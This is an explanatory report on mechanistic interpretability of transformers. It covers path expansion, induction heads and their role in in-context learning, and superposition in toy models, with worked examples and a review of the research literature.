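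Judged by size alone, path expansion makes a model's description worse. A one-layer model with 12 heads of width 64 has about 79 million weights, while its 25 expanded tables have about 62 billion entries. But a person can check what a table entry means, such as one that links "Israel" to "nes", which isn't possible for a single weight in W_V. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that a good explanation should also expose the structure a model has learned, which it defines as whatever allows a description shorter than the observations.

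One can measure how much a shorter description of a model loses. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer models with one head to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one below it, and copies what it attends to. They then proved a minimum accuracy for each model, using more of this explanation in some proofs than in others.

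| Basis of the proof | Operations needed | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checking the direct path, QK and OV tables separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Using more of the short explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Separating the paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lost less than five percentage points, so path expansion is more than a change of notation. The shortest of the three proofs lost much more. Gross and colleagues attribute this to small irregularities in the weights that their explanation doesn't cover. These irregularities hardly affect the models in practice, but a proof must assume that they combine in the worst way.

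Finding the largest of four numbers is also unusually easy to summarize. Lillicrap and Kording expect most of what a capable network learns to be hard to compress, because the world is full of particular facts. For example, no rule shorter than the fact itself would let you predict that "Obama" follows "Barack". If they are right, a summary of a one-layer language model could describe its copying heads in a few lines, but would have to list much of the table entry by entry.

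## Induction heads: how two attention layers continue a repeated pattern

A one-layer model can learn that "Potter" often follows "Harry", but this doesn't help it with any other pair of names. With a second attention layer, a model can use one rule for all pairs, including pairs that never occurred in its training text. If the current token appeared earlier in the context, the model predicts the token that followed it there. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer attention-only models learn this rule. They named the heads that implement it "induction heads", after inductive reasoning, in which one infers that what happened before will happen again.

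### Three ways to use an earlier head's output

A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the first-layer heads. It reads the stream through its query, key and value matrices, so there are three ways in which an earlier head can affect it:

- In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the query at the present position, and so what the later head attends to from there.
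- In key composition, the earlier head's output changes the key at some other position, and so which queries match that position.
- In value composition, the earlier head's output changes the value at a position, and so what the later head copies from it.

The hand-built model that completed "Ice is not" used value composition to pass information about the cold subject from "Ice" through "is" to "not". Together, its two heads acted like a single head that attends from "not" to "Ice".

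Path expansion shows that this is true in general. A two-layer attention-only model is

T = W_U · (1 + sum over h₂ of A^h₂ ⊗ W_OV^h₂) · (1 + sum over h₁ of A^h₁ ⊗ W_OV^h₁) · W_E

where h₁ runs over the first-layer heads and h₂ over the second-layer heads. Multiplying out the brackets gives the direct path, a term for each head alone, and a term for each pair of heads:

(A^h₂ A^h₁) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E)

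The term for a pair of heads has the same form as the term for a single head, with one attention pattern and one table of effects on the logits. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. If h₂ puts 0.8 of its attention on "is", and h₁ at "is" puts 0.5 of its attention on "Ice", the route through "is" gives "Ice" a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

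A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 24 ordinary heads and 144 virtual ones. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in large models. An ordinary head has many dimensions for copying, more than it needs for a small task such as checking whether a text is in the past tense. Virtual heads could also combine two simple patterns into a more specific one, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

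Query and key composition can't be reduced to a combined head in this way, because they change the attention pattern itself. Let *x* be a position's embedding and *h* what the first layer added there. The score that position *i* gives to position *j* in the second layer is then

(xᵢ + hᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (xⱼ + hⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + hᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + xᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ + hᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ

The term xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. The term with hᵢ alone is query composition, the term with hⱼ alone is key composition, and the last term combines them. Since *h* contains information from other positions, the score can depend on tokens at positions other than *i* and *j*. Value composition can only chain attention patterns that the two heads already have.

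### "Harry Potter … Harry"

An induction head needs key composition with a previous-token head, a first-layer head that attends from each position to the one before it. Here is a hand-built version for the text "Harry Potter smiled and Harry", with a start marker in front. The residual stream has one set of coordinates for the token at a position and another for the token before it.

1. At each position, the previous-token head copies the identity of the preceding token into the second set of coordinates. The position of "Potter" now records that "Harry" came before it.
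2. At the last "Harry", the induction head forms a query from the first set of coordinates, with the value 10 for "Harry". At every position it forms a key from the second set.
3. The dot product is 10 where the recorded predecessor is "Harry" and 0 everywhere else, so the head attends to "Potter".
4. The head's OV circuit uses the first set of coordinates. It raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to by 5 times the attention weight.

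| Token | Recorded predecessor | Score from the last "Harry" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Start marker | 0 | 0.00005 |
| Harry | Start marker | 0 | 0.00005 |
| Potter | Harry | 10 | 0.9998 |
| smiled | Potter | 0 | 0.00005 |
| and | smiled | 0 | 0.00005 |
| Harry | and | 0 | 0.00005 |

(The start marker has nothing before it, so the previous-token head attends to the marker itself.) If all the logits were 0 before this, "Potter" now has a logit of 5.0 and a probability of 97% in this vocabulary of five tokens.

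The head matches the present token against each position's recorded predecessor and copies whichever token is at the matching position, so the circuit would work equally well with any other two tokens in place of "Harry" and "Potter". If the present token hasn't occurred before, a trained induction head attends to the start marker and writes almost nothing.

One ordinary attention layer can't do this, because each head calculates its score for "Potter" from only "Potter" and the current token. To continue the repeated pattern, a model must follow "Harry Potter met Ron Weasley and Harry" with "Potter" and "Harry Weasley met Ron Potter and Harry" with "Weasley", but both texts contain the same tokens and end with "Harry". If we leave position aside, every head in a one-layer model gives each token the same attention in both texts, so the model makes the same prediction. A head may favour certain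 positions, but its score for "Potter" still can't depend on which name comes before that token.

A model can also continue repeated patterns with query composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. In the example, an earlier head would attend from the last "Harry" to the first one and copy its position. The induction head would then shift that position forward by one and attend to the token there.

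### Evidence from weights and random tokens

Elhage and colleagues analyzed one two-layer model in detail. For each pair of heads, they multiplied the matrices through which the earlier head could affect the later one's queries, keys or values. They compared the size of the product with the sizes of the separate matrices and with the result for random matrices. Only key composition was significant, and it linked several second-layer heads to a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. (A software bug caused an error in their published diagram of these measurements, and they later added a corrected one.)

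If these second-layer heads work as described, two tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues, a test Elhage and colleagues also used to detect copying. In the first, the OV table, each token should raise its own logit. The second comes from the key-composition term and has a score for each pair of present token and recorded predecessor, which should be highest when the two match. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both measures.

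Elhage and colleagues considered whether this test was circular, since they had selected the heads by their key composition. But strong key composition only means that the product of the matrices is large, which gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. The OV circuit also played no part in the selection.

They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The usual statistics about which words follow which are useless here, so a head could not use them to choose plausible words to copy. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token in the earlier repetition.

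It remained possible that the virtual heads mattered together even though no single one stood out. To check, Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns from a normal run and ran the model twice more:

1. In the first run, they saved each head's output and put zeros in its place. The loss in this run was that of the direct path alone.
2. In the second run, they gave each head's output the value saved in the first. This restored the effect of each head alone but not of chains of two heads.

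The difference in loss between these two runs is the contribution of single heads, most of which came from the second layer. Any further improvement in the full model comes from virtual heads, and this improvement was small. Freezing the attention patterns leaves query and key composition intact, so the small contribution from virtual heads is compatible with an important role for induction heads.

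### An abrupt change early in training

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed a much broader hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They expected induction heads in large models to continue approximate patterns as well as exact ones. If A* is similar to A and B* to B, a head might use an earlier A* followed by B* to predict B after A. For example, A* and A could be the same word in two languages.

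"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers, some without MLP layers, and full-scale ones with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Because the weights of large models are hard to read, the paper defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

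"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th. This report reverses the subtraction so that a higher score means more in-context learning. Since loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, a score of 0.4 means that the geometric mean of p is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

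In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. For large models, this was roughly the first 1–2% of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training curve had a visible bump. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

The changes were in predictions that an induction head would affect. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

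After the change, the score stayed near 0.4 in every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues found this strange, and they point out that a reduction of 0.4 is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so equal scores need not mean that the models learn from context in the same way.

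### Six arguments and their grades

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments for their hypothesis and graded most of them by strength. In each cell below, the first grade is for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, and the second is for the claim that they account for most of it. A dash means they gave no grade.

| Argument | Kind of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
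|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlation | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | Intervention | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| 3. Ablating induction heads lowers the score | Causal | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | – |
| 4. Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | Examples | – | – | Plausibility only |
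| 5. The mechanism explains why they should help | Mechanism | Strong / weak | Strong / – | Medium / – |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | Analogy | – | – | Analogy only |
| Overall | | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | Medium / medium |

They acknowledged another possible explanation for the timing in argument 1. The models might learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together. They also had only about 15 snapshots from training for the full-scale models, so two changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous.

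For argument 2, they trained models with "smeared keys", in which each head can mix a position's key with the key before it:

new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With s = 0.1, nine tenths of the key at "Potter" comes from "Harry", so a later "Harry" can attend to it without a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys showed the abrupt change, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing alone, because the hypothesis predicted the result. But it shows only that an induction mechanism is enough to produce the change, and large models may also use other mechanisms.

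Argument 3 is the strongest. In small attention-only models, ablations indicated that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating most other heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this damages ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that the model can predict only with help from the context, so the score can rise even when the model gets worse. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models.

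They also warned that the results of ablating heads are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because in-context learning may come from attention and MLP layers working together. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) supports this concern. It ablated the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models, then the MLP layer next to it, and found that the MLP layer mattered about as much or more for copying from the context. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, ablating the head lowered the score by 1.41, and ablating the MLP layer lowered it by 2.16.

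The examples in argument 4 come from the 13-billion-parameter model. One induction head attended to the corresponding words in a translation of the same sentence. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number gives the line's type. There are four types, because each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, compared with roughly 25% if it had ignored type. Both heads also met the definition on random tokens, but a few chosen examples can't show how common such heads are.

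Argument 5 compares an induction head to a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar earlier case and improves as it gets more cases. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) makes this notion of similarity more precise by proving that a two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from longer and shorter matches. Suppose the text ends in "young Harry". A position that follows an earlier "young Harry" might score 2, one that follows some other "Harry" 1, and an unrelated one 0. Softmax gives these positions weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With scores ten times as large, the longest match would get nearly all the attention. Older statistical language models also blend predictions from contexts of different lengths, so that they can still make a prediction when the longest context is new.

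On argument 6, Olsson and colleagues note that larger models have more heads, and therefore more room for other kinds of composition. Above some size, these might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

### Loss scores and few-shot tasks

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is narrower than a falling loss. The prompt contains several examples of a task, and the model has to continue with a new case. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Copying an earlier token can't produce this answer, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose the falling loss as their definition because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

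Other researchers had meanwhile found heads that seem to represent the task itself. To identify these heads, they averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's normal output with this average. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task. The sum of these heads' average outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

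*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. However, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

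This correlation affects ablation experiments. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they left the top function vector heads in place, ablating induction heads had little effect, and in models above 1 billion parameters it reduced accuracy no more than ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Earlier experiments may therefore have attributed to induction heads an effect that came from heads scoring high on both measures.

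The loss score gave nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads lowered the score more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, ablating either kind of head had little more effect than ablating random heads.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three models of 3 billion parameters or slightly fewer. Function vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the loss score. One model was an ordinary transformer, another began training with four layers and gained more by duplicating existing ones, and the third applied one block of layers twice.

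They also ablated 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position in the text. The damage from ablating function vector heads stayed about the same from early in the text onwards, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing. In the two unusual models, induction heads eventually became more important for predicting later tokens, but in the ordinary one, function vector heads remained more important throughout. The loss score doesn't capture the steady damage from ablating function vector heads because it measures only the difference between two positions, so equal damage at both cancels out.

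The 2022 hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well for the quantity Olsson and colleagues measured, but not for few-shot learning in larger models. Induction heads still matter for tasks that require copying in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) asked models to recall items from the prompt in sequence. Ablating induction heads impaired this recall more than ablating random heads.

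### Do induction heads come first?

Induction heads might also be necessary for few-shot learning as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many induction heads later became function vector heads, and none changed the other way. Few-shot accuracy started to rise when the induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

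They also consider that these heads might perform both functions, and that the heads' induction scores fall as they develop other functions. This explanation fits less well with their finding that function vector heads with low induction scores are important. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), several function vector heads in the model GPT-J attended to the example answers in a prompt, much as induction heads might, but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

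*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by training a 1-billion-parameter model in a way that discourages induction. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the text, the second token of the repeated pair didn't count towards the loss. In "Harry Potter smiled and Harry Potter", for example, the last "Potter" wouldn't count. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

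The new model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained one. Excluding an equal number of random tokens had almost no effect on copying, at least in the first 5,000 steps. The usual abrupt change did not occur, and the loss score got worse during training. Yet the model learned few-shot tasks like the one about capitals at about the same time as the normal model. On 34 such tasks, the two models' average accuracies were:

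| Prompts | Normal training | Repeated pairs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example has the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Some of the normal model's success on standard prompts came from copying answers that happened to appear among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the loss score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model's score no longer jumped suddenly. They conclude that the score mainly tracks copying.

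This is strong evidence against the idea that few-shot learning requires the abrupt change. The new model still developed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the result doesn't show that they are unnecessary. Accuracy was also low in both models, and the main comparison used one training run of each.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found evidence for the 2022 hypothesis by changing the training data. In four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, they estimated which training samples contributed most to forming induction heads. Many were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and meaningless strings of repeated characters. Removing these samples, which made up at most 10% of the data in the relevant period, delayed the formation of the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding random samples had neither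 effect. In-context learning improved when the heads formed sooner and worsened when they were delayed.

Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence of a link between the two. But their method also changes how much repetition a model receives in training, which could affect other copying mechanisms. The models were also small, and in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function vector heads were still about equally important for few-shot tasks.

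## Superposition: storing more features than dimensions

Unlike attention-only models, most transformers have MLP layers, and many neurons in those layers are polysemantic. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. Each neuron is then part of several features' directions, so it responds to all of those features. Earlier papers, including *Zoom In*, had speculated about superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) used small networks to show that training can produce it, and under what conditions.

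Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove the superposition hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, points out that features whose directions are at right angles don't interfere with each other, but can still produce polysemantic neurons if those directions don't line up with the neurons, like the French and legal directions in the earlier example. Random starting weights can also leave several features on one neuron, even in a network that has more neurons than it needs.

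### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with *m* dimensions can hold only *m* directions at right angles to one another. If the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *m*. Two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/√m in size. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.036 in 768 dimensions, where the angle is about 2 degrees from a right angle.

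If *n* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions and *n* is larger than *m*, at least one pair must have a dot product of at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

in size. For 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions, this is 0.0995.

Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, because interference adds up even when the overlap between each pair of features is small. Suppose every overlap is 0.1 in size, with a random sign. One active feature of strength 1 causes a false reading of size 0.1 in each of the others. With 25 active features the errors partly cancel, and a typical false reading is 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. With 100 it is 1, as large as the reading of an active feature. Mathematicians studying a similar problem, called compressed sensing, had already shown that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements if most of the numbers are zero.

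Elhage and colleagues used a result from that field to estimate how many features a layer can hold. If each of *n* features is active with probability *p*, a model that recovers them all accurately needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to −*n p* log *p*. If we ignore an unknown constant factor, this allows about 4 features per dimension when *p* = 0.1, 22 when *p* = 0.01 and 145 when *p* = 0.001. For a fixed *p*, the number of features the model can recover grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially.

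### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues imagined a large network in which every feature has its own neuron, and asked whether a smaller layer could store that network's activations. Nobody has a list of the true features of language or images, so they made up the data. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a list *x* of *n* features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
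2. Compress the list into *m* dimensions: h = Wx. Column *i* of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature *i*.
3. Rebuild the list: x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).
4. Compute the loss, the sum over all features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)², and adjust W and the biases *b* to reduce it.

The importance Iᵢ represents how much feature i would help with a real task. For a network that classifies dog breeds, a detector for floppy ears would have high importance.

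The model compresses features with a matrix W and rebuilds them with its transpose, Wᵀ. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explanatory blog post, explains that Wᵀ would be the ideal matrix for reading the features back if their directions were exactly perpendicular and had length 1, so it should also work well for nearly perpendicular ones. In WᵀW, the table of dot products between feature directions, entries of 1 on the diagonal mark stored features, and nonzero entries elsewhere mark interference. The bias lets the model output the average value of a feature it doesn't store, and a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference.

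A model with two dimensions and five features of differing importance stored more of the features as sparsity increased. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Models with 20 features and 5 dimensions, or 80 features and 20 dimensions, behaved similarly. The less important features were the first to share dimensions as sparsity increased.

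### Feature benefit and interference

A version of the model without ReLU never benefits from superposition. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a formula adapted from earlier work on linear networks, in which the loss is roughly

sum over i of Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + sum over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum, which "Toy Models of Superposition" calls feature benefit, falls as the model stores more features. The second sum is interference. For two features of importance 1 in one dimension, storing only one gives a loss of 1 + 0 = 1. Storing both as opposites, with weights 1 and −1, gives 0 + 2 = 2. Shrinking the weights to 0.71 and −0.71 gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which only ties with storing one feature. If one feature is more important than the other, storing that feature alone is better than any mixture.

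ReLU changes the interference term. When feature *i* is active alone with strength 1, the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + sum over j ≠ i of Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

If the dot product of two features' directions is negative, ReLU sets the false signal to zero. Two features stored in opposite directions have a dot product of −1, so they cause no loss as long as only one of them is active.

Removing positive interference requires a negative bias. In a pentagon of directions of length 1, each feature has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two features. ReLU removes the negative signals. The model can remove the positive ones by setting the biases to −0.45 and lengthening every direction until its squared length is 1.45. A feature of strength 1 then gives an output of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 = 0. But a feature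 of strength 0.5 gives an output of only 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27, so the bias also weakens real signals.

These calculations assume that one feature is active at a time. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, exactly one is active in 20% of inputs and two or more are active in 2%. As sparsity rises, inputs with one active feature increasingly determine which arrangement has the lowest loss.

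### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be worked out exactly, is a model with one dimension and two equally important features. Each feature is active with probability *p*, and when active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The model can store the first feature perfectly and always output the average of the second, which is p/2. The loss is then the variance of the second feature. Its average square is p/3 and the square of its average is p²/4, so the loss is

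p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, the model can store the features as opposites, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both outputs are exact if at most one feature is active. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, then *h* is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.3. In general, each error equals the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, there are two errors, and both features are active with probability p². The loss is therefore

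p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

| p | Store one, output the other's average | Store as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, and superposition is better when p is lower. Its advantage grows as features become rarer, because its loss depends on both features being active together.

The threshold depends on the distribution of the features. If they can only be 0 or 1, the same comparison is between p(1 − p) and 2p², so superposition is better below p = 1/3. Shi and colleagues use on/off features to compare ways of reading the stored value. When two features are stored in opposite directions, the best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variance at any sparsity. A ReLU reading explains 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. A linear probe that performs poorly is therefore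 weak evidence that a feature is absent.

### Phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and only one dimension to store them in. They varied the sparsity of both features and made the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Their phase diagram of the results for the second feature has three regions, in which the model drops that feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features in opposite directions along it.

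The formulas above reproduce this pattern. If the second feature has importance r, storing only the first gives a loss of r(p/3 − p²/4), and storing both in opposite directions gives a loss of (1 + r)p²/6. For r = 0.1, superposition has the lower loss only when p is below 0.16. The threshold is also 0.16 for r = 10, but above it the model stores only the second feature.

The boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement switches from one set of weights to another. In the equal-importance example, the lowest achievable loss is continuous at p = 4/7, but its slope drops from 0.38 to 0.05, and physicists call such a jump in slope a first-order phase change.

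The comparison covers only a few candidate sets of weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found another outcome. When both features are important and often active, both weights can be near 0.71, so the model stores roughly the average of the two features. In the example above, the loss is then p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the model stores one feature and outputs the other's mean value, but without a bias. McGrath also found that some transitions are gradual, which explains a blurry area in the trained models' diagram.

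McGrath and researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, each replicated parts of the work. Redwood's researchers found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a related model with a simpler loss, in which features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, which for on/off features means being active less than about 21% of the time. Sparsity favours superposition in all these models, but no single threshold applies to them.

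### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues also studied larger models with 30 dimensions and 400 features of equal importance and sparsity. The squared length of a feature's direction is about 1 if the model stores the feature and about 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared lengths is the approximate number of stored features. They divided 30 by this sum to get the dimensions per stored feature. As sparsity increased, this number stayed near 1 over a wide range of sparsity levels, and then near 1/2 over another. At 1/2, the model stores about 60 of the 400 features.

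They also measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature has:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / sum over j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature *i* scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. For a pentagon of directions of length 1, the sum is

1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5

so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5, and the five features together use 5 × 2/5 = 2 dimensions. In general, the fractions of all stored features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

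The measured fractions clustered at a few values, each of which corresponds to a geometric shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere. When all features are equally important, their directions have length 1 and there are no biases, minimizing interference is a version of the same problem. Larger arrangements consist of small shapes at right angles to one another. For example, the five points of a triangular bipyramid (two pyramids joined at a triangular base) form a triangle and an opposite pair. Each point in the triangle has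 a fraction of 2/3 and each point in the pair has a fraction of 1/2, so the fractions add up to 3. Features in different groups don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up at once.

In the first three shapes of the table, all dot products between different features are negative, so the model recovers any single active feature exactly. But the three directions of a triangle add up to zero, so if all three features are equally active, *h* is the same as when none are, and no method of reading *h* could tell the two cases apart.

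When features differ, the shapes they form distort gradually and then change abruptly. Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon progressively rarer, and the other four moved towards it. When it was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best solution changed to two opposite pairs and left out the rare feature. Changes during training can also be abrupt. In one model, features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another, and the loss fell suddenly each time.

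Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to their model. Their caution was reasonable, because Shi and colleagues report that the simpler loss tends to produce one large block of overlapping features instead of many small shapes.

### Computing with shared neurons

The toy model only stores features, but a layer of a real network also has to compute new ones, which it does with neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of model to compute the absolute value of each feature. It has a hidden layer of ReLU neurons and separate input and output matrices, and its features can now range from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature.

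With 100 features and 40 neurons, this method covers 20 features. The model used it when the features were always active, and every neuron had a single meaning. When features were active 10% of the time, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At frequencies between these two, the neurons for the most important features kept a single meaning, while others in the same layer served many minor features.

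In one such model, Elhage and colleagues traced how shared neurons avoid errors. One neuron had input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B.

- If A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to A's output, which is correct, and 4 to B's, which is badly wrong.
- If B is −1 and A is 0, the activation is ½. It adds 1 to B's output, which is correct, and only ¼ to A's.

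With equal weights, both errors would have been 1. The uneven weights concentrate the interference on B, where a second neuron helps remove it. When A is positive, that neuron activates and pushes B's output below zero, and the output ReLU then sets it to 0.

Later theoretical work addresses how many features a layer can compute in this way. Suppose a network has to compute AND for every pair of 1,000 on/off features, so that each output is 1 only if both features are. Using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a layer that needs far fewer if the inputs are sparse. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are. The AND of a particular pair can be read by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both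 features. The number of neurons grows roughly as the 2/3 power of the number of features, rather than as the square. These results describe the limit of very many features and do not show whether training would find such weights.

Computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of tasks, including ANDs of pairs, a network that computes *k* features needs at least on the order of √(k log k) neurons. Storing the features can take as few as log k. For a million features, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, that is about 4,500 neurons to compute them and 20 to store them. Shi and colleagues point out that the higher bound applies to a design that can be set to compute any function in a large family. A network built for one particular function may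 need fewer neurons.

Whether training produces such computation depends on details of the task. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over networks with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that their network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the target outputs had accidentally mixed the features, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

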